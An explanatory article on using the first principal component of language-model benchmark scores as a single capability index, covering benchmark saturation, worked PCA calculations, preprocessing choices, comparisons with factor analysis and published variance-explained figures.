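# The first principal component of benchmark scores as a capability index for language models

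## Why summarise many benchmark scores in one number?

The first principal component of benchmark scores (PC-1) places language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a single scale of capability. To compute it, researchers collect the scores of many models on many tests and find the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. A model's value on that sum is its PC-1 score. Models that do well on one test mostly do well on the others, so this one number can keep much of the information in the full table of results. Researchers have used PC-1 to compare models of very different sizes, to check whether a safety test actually measures capability, and to forecast the performance of models not yet built.

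### What goes wrong with a single benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. HellaSwag, for instance, has 10,042 items, each a short description of a scene with four possible continuations, only one of them sensible. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the example of a woman with a bucket and a dog running around to avoid a bath. In the correct continuation, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. A model's score is the percentage of items for which it picks the correct continuation. MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, also offers four options per question. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems for which the model must produce the answer itself. HumanEval consists of small programming exercises.

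Percentages from different tests do not share a unit. Models that could do no better than guess on MMLU could still score 70 per cent on HellaSwag. Seeing this requires an outside measure of a model's size, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Llama-2-7B belongs to a model family, a group of models of different sizes that share one training recipe. The other two Llama-2 models have 13 and 70 billion parameters.

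*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collects benchmark scores for 77 openly available models from 21 families. The models are now old, but they cover an unusually wide range, and six of them are enough to show the problem with relying on any single benchmark.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | HellaSwag (%) | MMLU (%) | HumanEval (%) |
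|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 27.2 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 2.2 × 10²² | 70.3 | 25.6 | 11.6 |
| StarCoderBase (15.5B) | 9.3 × 10²² | 47.2 | 32.1 | 34.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 77.7 | 43.8 | 12.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 87.3 | 69.8 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 88.0 | 79.2 | 52.4 |

The largest Pythia model took about 166 times as much compute to train as the smallest. On HellaSwag, the smallest model scores close to guessing and the largest scores 70%. On MMLU, both score about 25%, which is what blind guessing earns on a four-option test, so someone who saw only the MMLU scores would conclude that the Pythia models were all equally useless. Among stronger models, HellaSwag is the less informative benchmark. Llama-3-70B took seven and a half times the compute of Llama-2-70B and gained less than one point on HellaSwag, but more than nine on MMLU.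 Someone who saw only the HellaSwag scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped in 2024.

Tests without answer options also have a floor, at zero. The four smallest models in Meta's OPT family all scored 0 on HumanEval, even though they span a twentyfold range of compute.

The flattening at the top is called saturation. Leading models score so close to a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates them. HellaSwag was nearly saturated in 2024, since OpenAI had reported 95.3% for GPT-4 (under its own test conditions). *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must approach the best level that the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models bunch together well below any ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, which a better kind of model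 can end.

One index of how closely the top models are tied is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index equals 1 when the top five tie and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7 or more, which means the top five models were within about 0.6 standard errors of one another. Older benchmarks reached 0.7 more often.

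The exact count is uncertain. Akhtar and colleagues computed the error as if a test of n items had only √n, so that huge tests would not dominate the results. A benchmark with 10,000 questions therefore counts as one with 100. When they used the full n instead, the ordering of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five bands. The index also takes the best observed score as its ceiling, so models may have stopped improving on some of the 29 without having solved them. Still, anyone who had picked one benchmark to use permanently would have run a serious risk of picking one that no longer separates the best models.

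A single benchmark is also narrow, and newer or harder questions do not fix that. StarCoderBase and Llama-2-7B were trained with almost the same amount of compute, but StarCoderBase was trained mainly on code. It beats Llama-2-7B by 34 to 13 on HumanEval and loses by 47 to 78 on HellaSwag, so which model looks more capable depends on the benchmark.

Training compute is a yardstick with no floor or ceiling, but it measures the resources that went into a model, and for many purposes one wants to know how capable the model is. Developers of the leading commercial models also mostly don't disclose their training compute, and model families differ a great deal in how much capability they get from a given amount. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 matched Llama-2-7B on MMLU (43.9% against 43.8%) with about a seventieth of the compute, although, as Ruan and colleagues point out for the Phi family, this excludes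 the compute used to generate its synthetic training text.

### Why the scores can share one scale

The table above, without its compute column, is a small score matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Real ones are larger and have many missing scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses a matrix of 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and only 42% of its cells hold a score. Developers seldom run old benchmarks on new models, and the newest benchmarks did not exist when the old models came out.

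Correlation between its columns makes such a matrix compressible. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to +1. It is +1 when the scores on two benchmarks rise together along a straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation between them, and negative when models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, not the distances between their scores, which helps when one benchmark has begun to saturate and the relation is no longer linear.

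In the six rows above, HellaSwag and MMLU correlate at 0.77, MMLU and HumanEval at 0.78, and HellaSwag and HumanEval at 0.57. All three correlations are positive, even though StarCoderBase doesn't fit the pattern. Six hand-picked models are too few to establish a trend, but larger samples show the same one. Krakauer compared eight benchmarks pair by pair, and all 28 correlations were positive. The weakest was 0.42, between Winogrande (a reading-comprehension test) and MATH (competition mathematics), and the average was 0.82. The research organisation Epoch AI, which maintains a public database of benchmark results, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from the same category, such as two coding tests, correlate only slightly more strongly (0.79) than benchmarks from different categories (0.68).

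Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every pair of tests in a set correlates positively. The term comes from research on human intelligence, where correlations between different mental tests average about 0.45 to 0.50. A higher average for benchmarks would not show that language models are more "general" than people, because the size of a correlation depends heavily on which models or people are in the sample. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises all the correlations. The order is much less predictable among models from a single year. The positive signs are therefore a more reliable finding than the size of the correlations. Possible causes of the positive signs include shared training data and progress over time.

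The manifold means that the columns partly repeat one another, so a weighted sum can keep the part they share. If the columns were unrelated, any single number would lose most of the information in the matrix. The sum also compensates for some defects of the individual tests. MMLU scores barely differ among weak models and HellaSwag scores barely differ among strong ones, so combining them helps separate models in both groups. Ruan and colleagues found that PC-1 distinguishes models smoothly over at least five orders of magnitude of training compute, a far wider range than either test covers. For a specialist like StarCoderBase, the sum reflects weak results as well as strong ones. Because the calculation needs only scores, it also works for commercial models whose size and training data are secret.

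A plain average would also do some of this, and many leaderboards show one. An average gives each benchmark the same weight, while the weights in PC-1 come from the score matrix. These weights change when the matrix does, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a fixed scale.

A single number could also help forecast benchmark scores. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that some underlying general capability drives performance on many tasks. If so, a forecaster can predict that capability first and use it to estimate the individual scores, instead of extrapolating each benchmark separately from a few data points. Pimpale and colleagues want a measure that is easy to compute, available for a wide range of models, and predictive of many different benchmarks. PC-1 is available only for models that have been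 tested on every benchmark in the matrix.

### From school marks to model forecasts

The reasoning is more than a century old. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the psychologist Spearman (1904) compared the standing of preparatory school pupils in Classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell two musical tones apart. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 between tone discrimination and music to 0.83 between Classics and French, and he attributed them to a "common fundamental Function" behind all these abilities. Psychologists came to call it the general factor, or *g*, and they usually estimate it with factor analysis, which assumes that hidden variables explain why tests correlate. Principal component analysis is a similar method that summarises the scores without assuming any hidden variable.

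Researchers began applying these methods to language models once there were enough models. In June 2023, Burnell, Hao and colleagues applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes this as the first work of its kind. That October, Ilić released an early version of Ilić and Gignac's study, which looked for a general factor in leaderboard scores.

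After studying PC-1 itself, researchers began using it as a tool. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues used it, together with the next two components, as a surrogate for scale, so that they could fit one scaling curve to models from different families. In July 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues used it in *Safetywashing* as a control for capability, to find out which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used it as an intermediate step in forecasting a model's score on a particular benchmark from its release date.

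All three uses rely on the same number, but each requires something different to be true of it. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity, which the correlations establish, from *g* as a cause, a single capacity inside the test-taker that makes the scores rise together. An index can summarise a system without causing anything in it, and such a summary may be enough for ranking models. But referring to a model's "general capability" usually implies that there is an underlying cause.

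A single number can leave out important differences between models. StarCoderBase and Llama-2-7B would still be very different if their PC-1 scores were the same, and the scores would not help someone choose between them for programming work. How much this matters depends on how much of the variation between models the first component misses, and on whether that variation includes the skill or danger one cares about.

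It is unclear whether PC-1 extrapolates to future models, because its weights come from existing models and the benchmarks people chose to run on them. A forecast applies those weights to models built in new ways, after some of the benchmarks have saturated and been replaced. PC-1 covers a wider range of capability than any single benchmark, but it cannot rise further once every benchmark in the matrix has reached its ceiling.

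## How is the first principal component computed?

PC-1 comes from principal component analysis (PCA) of a score matrix with n models and p benchmarks, where xᵢⱼ is the score of model i on benchmark j. The steps are as follows.

1. Centre each column by subtracting the benchmark's mean score, x̄ⱼ, so that zero stands for the average model in the table.
2. If the benchmarks should start on an equal footing, also divide each column by its standard deviation, sⱼ. This gives the standardised scores zᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)/sⱼ.
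3. Form the p × p matrix that records how each pair of benchmarks varies together. Centred columns give the covariance matrix and standardised columns give the correlation matrix, R.
4. Find the eigenvector of that matrix with the largest eigenvalue. Its p entries are the weights w₁, …, wₚ.
5. Choose the sign of the weights so that a higher value means a more capable model.
6. Project each model onto the component: its PC-1 score is tᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + wₚzᵢₚ.

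Step 4 is the one that needs explaining. For standardised scores, the variance that PC-1 maximises is w′Rw, where w is the column of weights and w′ the same weights written as a row. Doubling all the weights would quadruple this variance, so the problem has no solution until something fixes their overall size. The usual condition is that the squared weights add up to 1. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show, the best weights under that condition must satisfy

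Rw = λw

for some number λ. A w of this kind is an eigenvector of R: multiplying it by the matrix stretches it by λ, its eigenvalue, without changing its direction. Multiplying both sides by w′ gives w′Rw = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance of the scores. The largest eigenvalue, λ₁, therefore belongs to PC-1. The next largest belongs to PC-2, the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with PC-1, and so on down to PC-p.

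All p eigenvalues together add up to the total variance in the matrix. The explained variance of PC-1 is its share of that total:

explained variance = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₚ)

Each standardised column has a variance of 1, so for standardised scores this is simply λ₁/p.

The analyst needs a rule for choosing the sign of w, because −w also satisfies the equation and different software may return either. The wrong sign would reverse the ranking of models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) orients each dimension so that it correlates positively with a model's mean standardised score.

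Papers use the word "loading" inconsistently. Jolliffe and Cadima use it for the entries of w. Others reserve it for the correlation between a benchmark and the component, which is wⱼ√λ₁ for standardised scores. *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* argues for distinguishing the two. Here "weight" always means wⱼ.

### A worked example with five models

Five models and three benchmarks from Ruan and colleagues' collection are enough to do the whole calculation by hand. BLOOM-7B1 is an early multilingual model, and CodeLlama-34B is a Llama-2 model that Meta trained further on code. Each cell of the table gives the raw score as a fraction, followed by the standardised score in brackets.

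| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | PC-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.2625 (−1.36) | 0.6200 (−1.53) | 0.0488 (−1.18) | −2.36 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4380 (−0.53) | 0.7774 (−0.04) | 0.1280 (−0.80) | −0.78 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.5502 (0.01) | 0.7582 (−0.22) | 0.4756 (0.87) | 0.35 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.6983 (0.72) | 0.8733 (0.87) | 0.2988 (0.02) | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.7923 (1.16) | 0.8798 (0.93) | 0.5244 (1.10) | 1.84 |

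The means are 0.548 for MMLU, 0.782 for HellaSwag and 0.295 for HumanEval. The standard deviations, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator, are 0.210, 0.106 and 0.208, in the same order. MMLU correlates at 0.95 with HellaSwag and 0.83 with HumanEval, and HellaSwag correlates at 0.67 with HumanEval.

The row sums of the correlation matrix, including each benchmark's correlation of 1 with itself, are roughly proportional to the weights. They are 2.78 for MMLU, 2.62 for HellaSwag and 2.50 for HumanEval. Scaling them so that their squares add up to 1 gives 0.609, 0.574 and 0.548. Multiplying these values by the matrix and rescaling, a few times over, leads to the exact eigenvector, 0.610, 0.576 and 0.545. A benchmark therefore gets a large weight when it correlates strongly with the others. MMLU has the largest weight because it correlates strongly with both other benchmarks, and HumanEval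 has the smallest because its correlation with HellaSwag is relatively weak.

CodeLlama-34B's projection is 0.610 × 0.01 + 0.576 × (−0.22) + 0.545 × 0.87, or about 0.35. Its strong coding result puts it above the average of the five models, although it is about average on MMLU and below average on HellaSwag.

The largest eigenvalue is 2.64, so PC-1 explains 2.64/3 = 88% of the total variance. This is the average of the shares it explains in the three benchmarks, which are 98% for MMLU, 88% for HellaSwag and 78% for HumanEval. PC-2 explains another 11% of the total variance. It is roughly HellaSwag minus HumanEval and mainly separates CodeLlama-34B from the general-purpose models.

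### How preprocessing changes the weights

Step 2 was optional, but skipping it noticeably changes the result. Taking logits first also changes it. The logit of a score p is log(p/(1−p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. The next table shows the results of doing the calculation four ways on the same fifteen scores. The last column gives the gap between CodeLlama-34B and Llama-2-70B as a share of the distance from the weakest model to the strongest.

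| Preprocessing | MMLU weight | HellaSwag weight | HumanEval weight | Explained variance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 88% | 14% |
| Centred only | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 90% | 3% |
| Logits, standardised | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 91% | 19% |
| Logits, centred only | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 92% | 1% |

HellaSwag loses almost half its weight when the columns are centred but not standardised, although its correlations with the other two benchmarks stay the same. The five models' scores span only 26 points on HellaSwag, compared with 53 on MMLU and 48 on HumanEval, so its variance is about a quarter of theirs. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, so a column with low variance tends to get less weight.

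This matters for CodeLlama-34B because it trails Llama-2-70B by 12 points on HellaSwag. It also trails by 15 on MMLU, but leads by 18 on HumanEval. With standardised columns, MMLU contributes 0.43 to Llama-2-70B's lead on the component, HellaSwag 0.63 and HumanEval −0.46, so nearly all of the lead comes from HellaSwag. With centred columns, the same three contributions are 0.102, 0.036 and −0.116, which nearly cancel. The order of the five models is the same in all four rows of the table, but in the last row these two are practically tied, and a slightly higher HumanEval score for CodeLlama-34B would have reversed them.

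It is tempting to call standardisation the neutral choice. I don't think either choice is neutral.

Standardising makes a point on HellaSwag count almost twice as much as a point on MMLU (0.054 of PC-1 against 0.029), because these five models' scores are closer together on HellaSwag. If that is because the test is nearly saturated, standardising magnifies small and partly accidental differences. Centring the scores without standardising them lets the benchmark with the widest spread dominate PC-1, though a wide spread doesn't prove that a benchmark measures capability better.

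### Three published recipes

Ruan and colleagues centre the columns but do not scale them, because most of their scores already lie between 0 and 1. Columns with the same range can still differ in spread, as HellaSwag shows. Ruan and colleagues use iterated PCA to fill the empty cells, which make up less than 1% of the total. They first fill each gap with its column's mean. Then they run PCA, replace the filled-in values with values calculated from PC-1, and repeat these last two steps until the values settle or the loop has run 1,000 times.

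Iterated PCA assumes that a missing score follows the general pattern, which is wrong for a specialist model. If CodeLlama-34B had no HumanEval score in the five-model table, the method would fill the gap with 24%, half the model's actual score of 48%. This hardly matters when under 1% of cells are missing, but in a matrix with many gaps it would make the models look more one-dimensional than they are.

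Ren and colleagues standardise their twelve capability benchmarks and then project each model as in step 6. Every benchmark therefore enters with the same variance, and the weights depend only on the correlations. Standardising is hard to avoid when the columns have different units. Zhu, for example, includes GDPval, a test of professional work that uses Elo ratings computed from head-to-head comparisons of models' answers. Elo ratings differ by tens or hundreds of points while accuracies differ by fractions of 1, so without scaling PC-1 would be little more than the GDPval column. Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023), in *Principal Component Analysis*, give the same warning about a table of countries in which life expectancy, measured in years, would dominate indicators that run from 0 to 1.

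Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* has far more gaps to fill. It keeps benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and uses the best result across a model's different reasoning settings. Before running PCA, it converts the scores to logits and fills each gap from the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight. The published weights cover at least 18 benchmarks, so a model with only eight scores has more filled-in scores than real ones. Filling gaps from similar models can preserve a specialism if those models share it, which iterated PCA on one component cannot do, but it still adds no new information about the model. Epoch AI's description does not specify whether the columns are scaled before the PCA, which could matter, judging by the table above.

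On the logit scale, going from 90% to 95% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%, because it halves the errors. The logit also stretches differences between low scores. On HumanEval, the 8 points between BLOOM-7B1 and Llama-2-7B become 1.05 logits, while the 5 points between CodeLlama-34B and Llama-3-70B, near the middle of the scale, become only 0.20. This stretching raises HumanEval's weight to 0.77 in the last row of the table. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite logit, so an analyst has to move it slightly inwards first, and the size of that adjustment affects the result.

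On multiple-choice tests, the real floor is the guessing rate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* therefore transforms each score p into log((p−c)/(1−p)), where c is the score expected from guessing. This correction is sensible in principle but amplifies noise near the floor. On MMLU, where c is 0.25, BLOOM-7B1 scores 26.25% and Pythia-12B 25.63%. The correction turns this 0.62-point gap into 0.69 units, but puts Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, which are over nine points apart, only 0.56 units apart.

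Another option is to drop every model configuration that has a missing score, as Zhu does. This avoids invented scores but keeps only 96 of the 548 configurations on the leaderboard. Those 96 may not resemble the rest, because somebody chose to run them on every test.

### Why scores from two tables cannot be compared

A PC-1 score has meaning only within the table that produced it, because the means, standard deviations and weights all depend on the models in that table.

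Dropping BLOOM-7B1 from the example lowers the correlation between HellaSwag and HumanEval from 0.67 to 0.27, because much of it came from that model's low scores on both. Refitting with standardised columns then gives weights of 0.66, 0.57 and 0.48, and explained variance falls from 88% to 75%. CodeLlama-34B's score drops from 0.35 to −0.56, although its benchmark results are unchanged. Its distance from Llama-2-70B grows from 14% of the range to 34%, so shifting the zero point would not make the two sets of scores match.

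The spread of PC-1 scores also depends on the number of benchmarks. Their standard deviation is √λ₁, which is 1.6 in the five-model example. Ren and colleagues use twelve standardised benchmarks, and PC-1 explains about 71% of the variance for their chat models, so λ₁ is about 8.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.9. Their scores run from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. That 4.85 doesn't show that Mixtral is better than Llama-3-70B, which scores 1.84 in the table above, because the two scores are on different scales.

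The remedy is to fit the PCA once and apply the same transformation to every new model. Mistral-7B, for example, scores 0.6416 on MMLU, 0.8331 on HellaSwag and 0.2744 on HumanEval. With the means, standard deviations and weights from the original five models, its PC-1 score is 0.50, which can be validly compared with theirs and falls between CodeLlama-34B and Llama-2-70B. When Ruan and colleagues test forecasts, they fit the PCA on only the weaker models and apply the same transformation to the stronger ones, which also prevents the models being forecast from influencing the scale.

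### PC-1 and the plain average

If all p benchmarks had equal weights, each weight would be 1/√p, which is 0.577 for three benchmarks. The standardised weights in the example (0.61, 0.58 and 0.54) are so close to this that PC-1 correlates at 0.9999 with the plain average of the standardised scores. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) applies principal component analysis to sentiment scores that models from seven providers assigned to texts. The weights ran from 0.36 to 0.39, against 0.38 for exact equality, so that component was also in effect an average.

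Averaging the raw percentages gives a different result because it keeps the benchmarks' unequal spreads. The gap between CodeLlama-34B and Llama-2-70B is then 7% of the range, which falls between the standardised and the centred results. When all the benchmarks in a table correlate strongly, whether to standardise can therefore matter more for ranking models than whether to use PCA.

PCA and averaging can treat a benchmark very differently when it does not correlate with the others. In the country data of Greenacre and colleagues, PCA gives generosity a weight of −0.004 because it is almost unrelated to the other four indicators along the main direction. An average would give it a fifth of the total weight. Benchmark tables also contain such columns. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Pythia-70M scores 47.5% and the far larger Pythia-12B scores 33.0%. Averaging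 counts this difference in favor of the smallest model, whereas PCA can give the column a small or even negative weight.

Negative weights are awkward in a capability index because a better result on a negatively weighted benchmark lowers the score. In response to reviewers, Ruan and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, a related method without negative weights. Its components were easier to interpret, but they overlapped and had no natural order, so none could be identified as the main one, as PC-1 can.

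### PC-1 and factor analysis

With one general factor, factor analysis models each standardised score as

zᵢⱼ = lⱼfᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where fᵢ is the hidden ability of model i, lⱼ is how strongly benchmark j depends on it, and eᵢⱼ is everything peculiar to that benchmark, such as an odd answer format or mislabelled questions. Only the first term can make two benchmarks correlate. PCA has no separate place for the second term. In the comparison that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* draws, reading principal components as capabilities amounts to assuming that all the variance is shared, so the quirks of individual benchmarks leak into the capability scores.

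The difference between principal component analysis and factor analysis is clearest when every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation, r. With p benchmarks, PC-1 then explains (1 + (p−1)r)/p of the total variance. For three unrelated benchmarks (r = 0), this is 33%, although a factor model would find no common factor. For three benchmarks with r = 0.5, PC-1 explains 67% of the total variance, while the general factor explains 50%. With twelve benchmarks at the same correlation, the figures are 54% and 50%, so the results of the two methods get closer as benchmarks are added.

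Published percentages are easy to confuse because some are shares of total variance and others are shares of common variance. In Zhu's twelve-benchmark table, PC-1 has an eigenvalue of 9.53 and explains 9.53/12 = 79% of the total variance. Three factors together account for 10.45 of the 12 units of variance. The first factor accounts for 7.79 units, which Zhu reports as 74.5% of common variance but which is 65% of total variance.

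Factor analysis makes a finer distinction than PCA, but it needs more data and can fail outright. In a one-factor model with three benchmarks, the shared fraction of MMLU's variance must equal its correlation with HellaSwag times its correlation with HumanEval, divided by the correlation between those two. For the five models above, this is 0.95 × 0.83 / 0.67, or about 118%, which is impossible. PCA still returns an answer for the same table, and nothing in its output shows that a single common ability cannot account for these correlations.

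## How much of the variation does one component explain?

In large and varied collections of models, PC-1 usually explains 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. Published figures range from about half to 97 per cent, but some of these are for a general factor, and others are totals for several factors or components.

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed every model then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and reported a single factor. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, reported eight factors from 44 tasks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, reported one factor from ten newer benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Terminal Bench (command-line tasks).

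| Study | Year | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 2023 | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić, Open LLM Leaderboard | 2023 | 1,232 | 22 | Factor analysis | One factor, 85% |
| Ilić, GLUE leaderboard | 2023 | 88 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor, 85% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 2024 | 77 base | 8 | PCA, centred | PC-1 nearly 80%, three components about 97% |
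| Ren and colleagues | 2024 | 27 base | 12 | PCA, standardised | PC-1 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues | 2024 | 26 chat | 12 | PCA, standardised | PC-1 70.8% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 2024 | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor 66% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 2025 | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis | Eight factors, chosen to reach 85% |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Those with 8 or more scores | At least 18 | PCA on logits | PC-1 about half |
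| Haznitrama and colleagues | 2026 | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |

The results from 2023 and 2024 are out of date because they cover models such as GPT-3, BLOOM and Llama-2, and many of the benchmarks no longer distinguish good models from one another. Maimon and colleagues' sample is also older than the paper's date suggests, since it includes Falcon-7B and GPT-4o mini.

### Putting the figures on one scale

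The average correlation between benchmarks is enough to make most of these results comparable. Recall that, for p benchmarks that all correlate at r,

PC-1's share = (1 + (p−1)r) / p

Each row of the correlation matrix sums to the numerator, which is the eigenvalue when all the weights are equal. Real correlations are never all equal, but putting their mean into the formula still gives a minimum for PC-1's share. The result is the share that equally weighted standardised scores would capture, and PC-1's weights are the ones that capture the largest share.

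Ren and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.675 between their twelve capability benchmarks for chat models. From this, the formula gives (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12 = 70.2% as the share of variation explained by the first component, and the PCA gave 70.8%. The next table makes the same comparison for the other studies where this is possible.

| Study | Mean correlation | PC-1's minimum share | Published figure |
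|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 0.56 | 58% | 82% (three factors) |
| Ilić, Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.84 | 85% | 85% (one factor) |
| Ilić, GLUE leaderboard | 0.84 | 86% | 85% (one factor) |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 0.675 | 70% | 70.8% (PC-1) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 0.73 | 75% | 66% (general factor) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 0.75 | 77% | 75% (one factor) |

Haznitrama and colleagues report factor loadings, not correlations, so the average correlation of 0.75 is reconstructed from the loadings. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. GPQA Diamond has a loading of 0.943 and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, has a loading of 0.768, which implies a correlation of 0.72. Averaging over all 45 pairs of benchmarks gives 0.75. The published 75% is the mean of the ten squared loadings, which is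 a different quantity.

The 82% from Burnell and colleagues is the variation explained by three factors together, so it isn't comparable to the 85% from Ilić, which is for one factor. One component of Burnell and colleagues' table might explain less than 60%.

PC-1's share of the variance can be calculated exactly from the correlations Ilić and Gignac published. Its eigenvalue is 9.14 out of a total variance of 12, so it explains 76%, ten percentage points more than their general factor. Part of the gap arises because components, unlike factors, include variance specific to single tests. The rest arises because their model also has a second, narrower factor for the knowledge and reading tests and three extra links between pairs of similar tests, which account for shared variance that PC-1 would include.

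### Why the shares differ

PC-1's share of the variance probably depends most on how widely the models differ in ability. If each score is the sum of a shared ability and an independent benchmark-specific part, and the two have equal variance, any two benchmarks correlate at 0.5 and PC-1 explains 54% of the variance across twelve benchmarks. If adding much weaker and much stronger models doubles the standard deviation of ability, its variance quadruples. The correlation then rises to 4/(4+1) = 0.8 and PC-1's share to 82%, even though the original models and the benchmarks are the same.

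Ruan and colleagues' sample has such a spread, from models that score at chance on nearly every benchmark up to Llama-3-70B, and they warn that the result depends heavily on the models and benchmarks chosen. Ren and colleagues' results show the effect of changing only the models. With the same twelve benchmarks and method, PC-1 explains 78% of the variation among base models (before any training to follow instructions) and 71% among chat models.

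Epoch AI's "about half" is the outlier among the single-component results. If the columns were standardised, it implies a mean correlation of at most 0.5, well below the median rank correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI reports for its database. The filter may explain some of the difference, since it removes benchmarks from before 2023 and models with few scores, and with them much of the range from GPT-2 onwards. Missing data may also contribute, since filling many gaps from similar models could raise or lower the share. The leaderboard studies have almost no missing data; Ilić had to fill only 0.02% of the cells.

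The choice of benchmarks can change the share of variance explained just as much. Ilić began with 60 subtests, 57 of them from MMLU, and kept only those on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more. This removed subtests on which many models were guessing, whose scores would have correlated weakly with the others. Nearly all the remaining subtests were MMLU subjects, such as marketing, philosophy and world religions. These have loadings of up to 0.98, while TruthfulQA has a loading of 0.57, so the factor explains only 32% of its variance. The average across subtests is still 85% because about twenty are from MMLU and only one is TruthfulQA.

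Ilić and Gignac used the same leaderboard but included more mathematics, and the mean correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.73. Their three knowledge composites correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. The lowest correlation, 0.35, is between two tests that use different items from the same MMLU subject, elementary mathematics. Those tests have only 51 and 41 items, and short tests are noisy. Among the six tests with 52 items or fewer, the mean correlation is 0.63. A low share of variation explained by the first component can therefore reflect imprecise tests as well as distinct abilities.

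The tasks that Burnell and colleagues took from HELM, a broad 2022 test suite, are more varied. Some measure how well a model predicts the next word of ordinary text. Training a model to follow instructions tends to make it worse at this while improving its reasoning scores. Some correlations are even negative, such as the −0.25 between classifying film reviews and answering law-school admission questions. In newer work by Haznitrama and colleagues, a visual pattern-completion test correlates at only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks. PC-1 would explain much less of the variation in a table with several columns like that.

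The number of benchmarks has only a modest effect on the share of variation explained. At a correlation of 0.675, the formula gives 72% for eight benchmarks, 70% for twelve and 68% for 44.

Near-duplicate models probably have little effect on the share of variation the first component explains, but they make the sample look larger than it is and the estimates more certain than they are. Anyone can fine-tune Llama-2 slightly and upload the result as a new model, and hundreds of such copies would count as hundreds of independent observations. Ilić did not remove any. Ilić and Gignac started from 3,862 models and used a clustering algorithm to remove those with almost identical scores, which, with some smaller corrections, left 2,415. They then dropped models that had the same number of parameters and similar names, leaving 591. Their results were very similar for 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models.

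### Deciding how many components to keep

A table with p benchmarks has p components, as long as there are more models than benchmarks, and one of them will be the largest even if the scores are random. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding which components to take seriously.

The Kaiser rule is the simplest:

1. Standardise the columns, so that each benchmark has a variance of 1.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix.
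3. Keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1.

Kaiser's rule keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, because a component with a smaller eigenvalue carries less variance than a single standardized benchmark. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated and the sample infinite, every eigenvalue would be exactly 1. In a finite sample of such benchmarks, chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 and others below, so the rule keeps components that reflect only chance.

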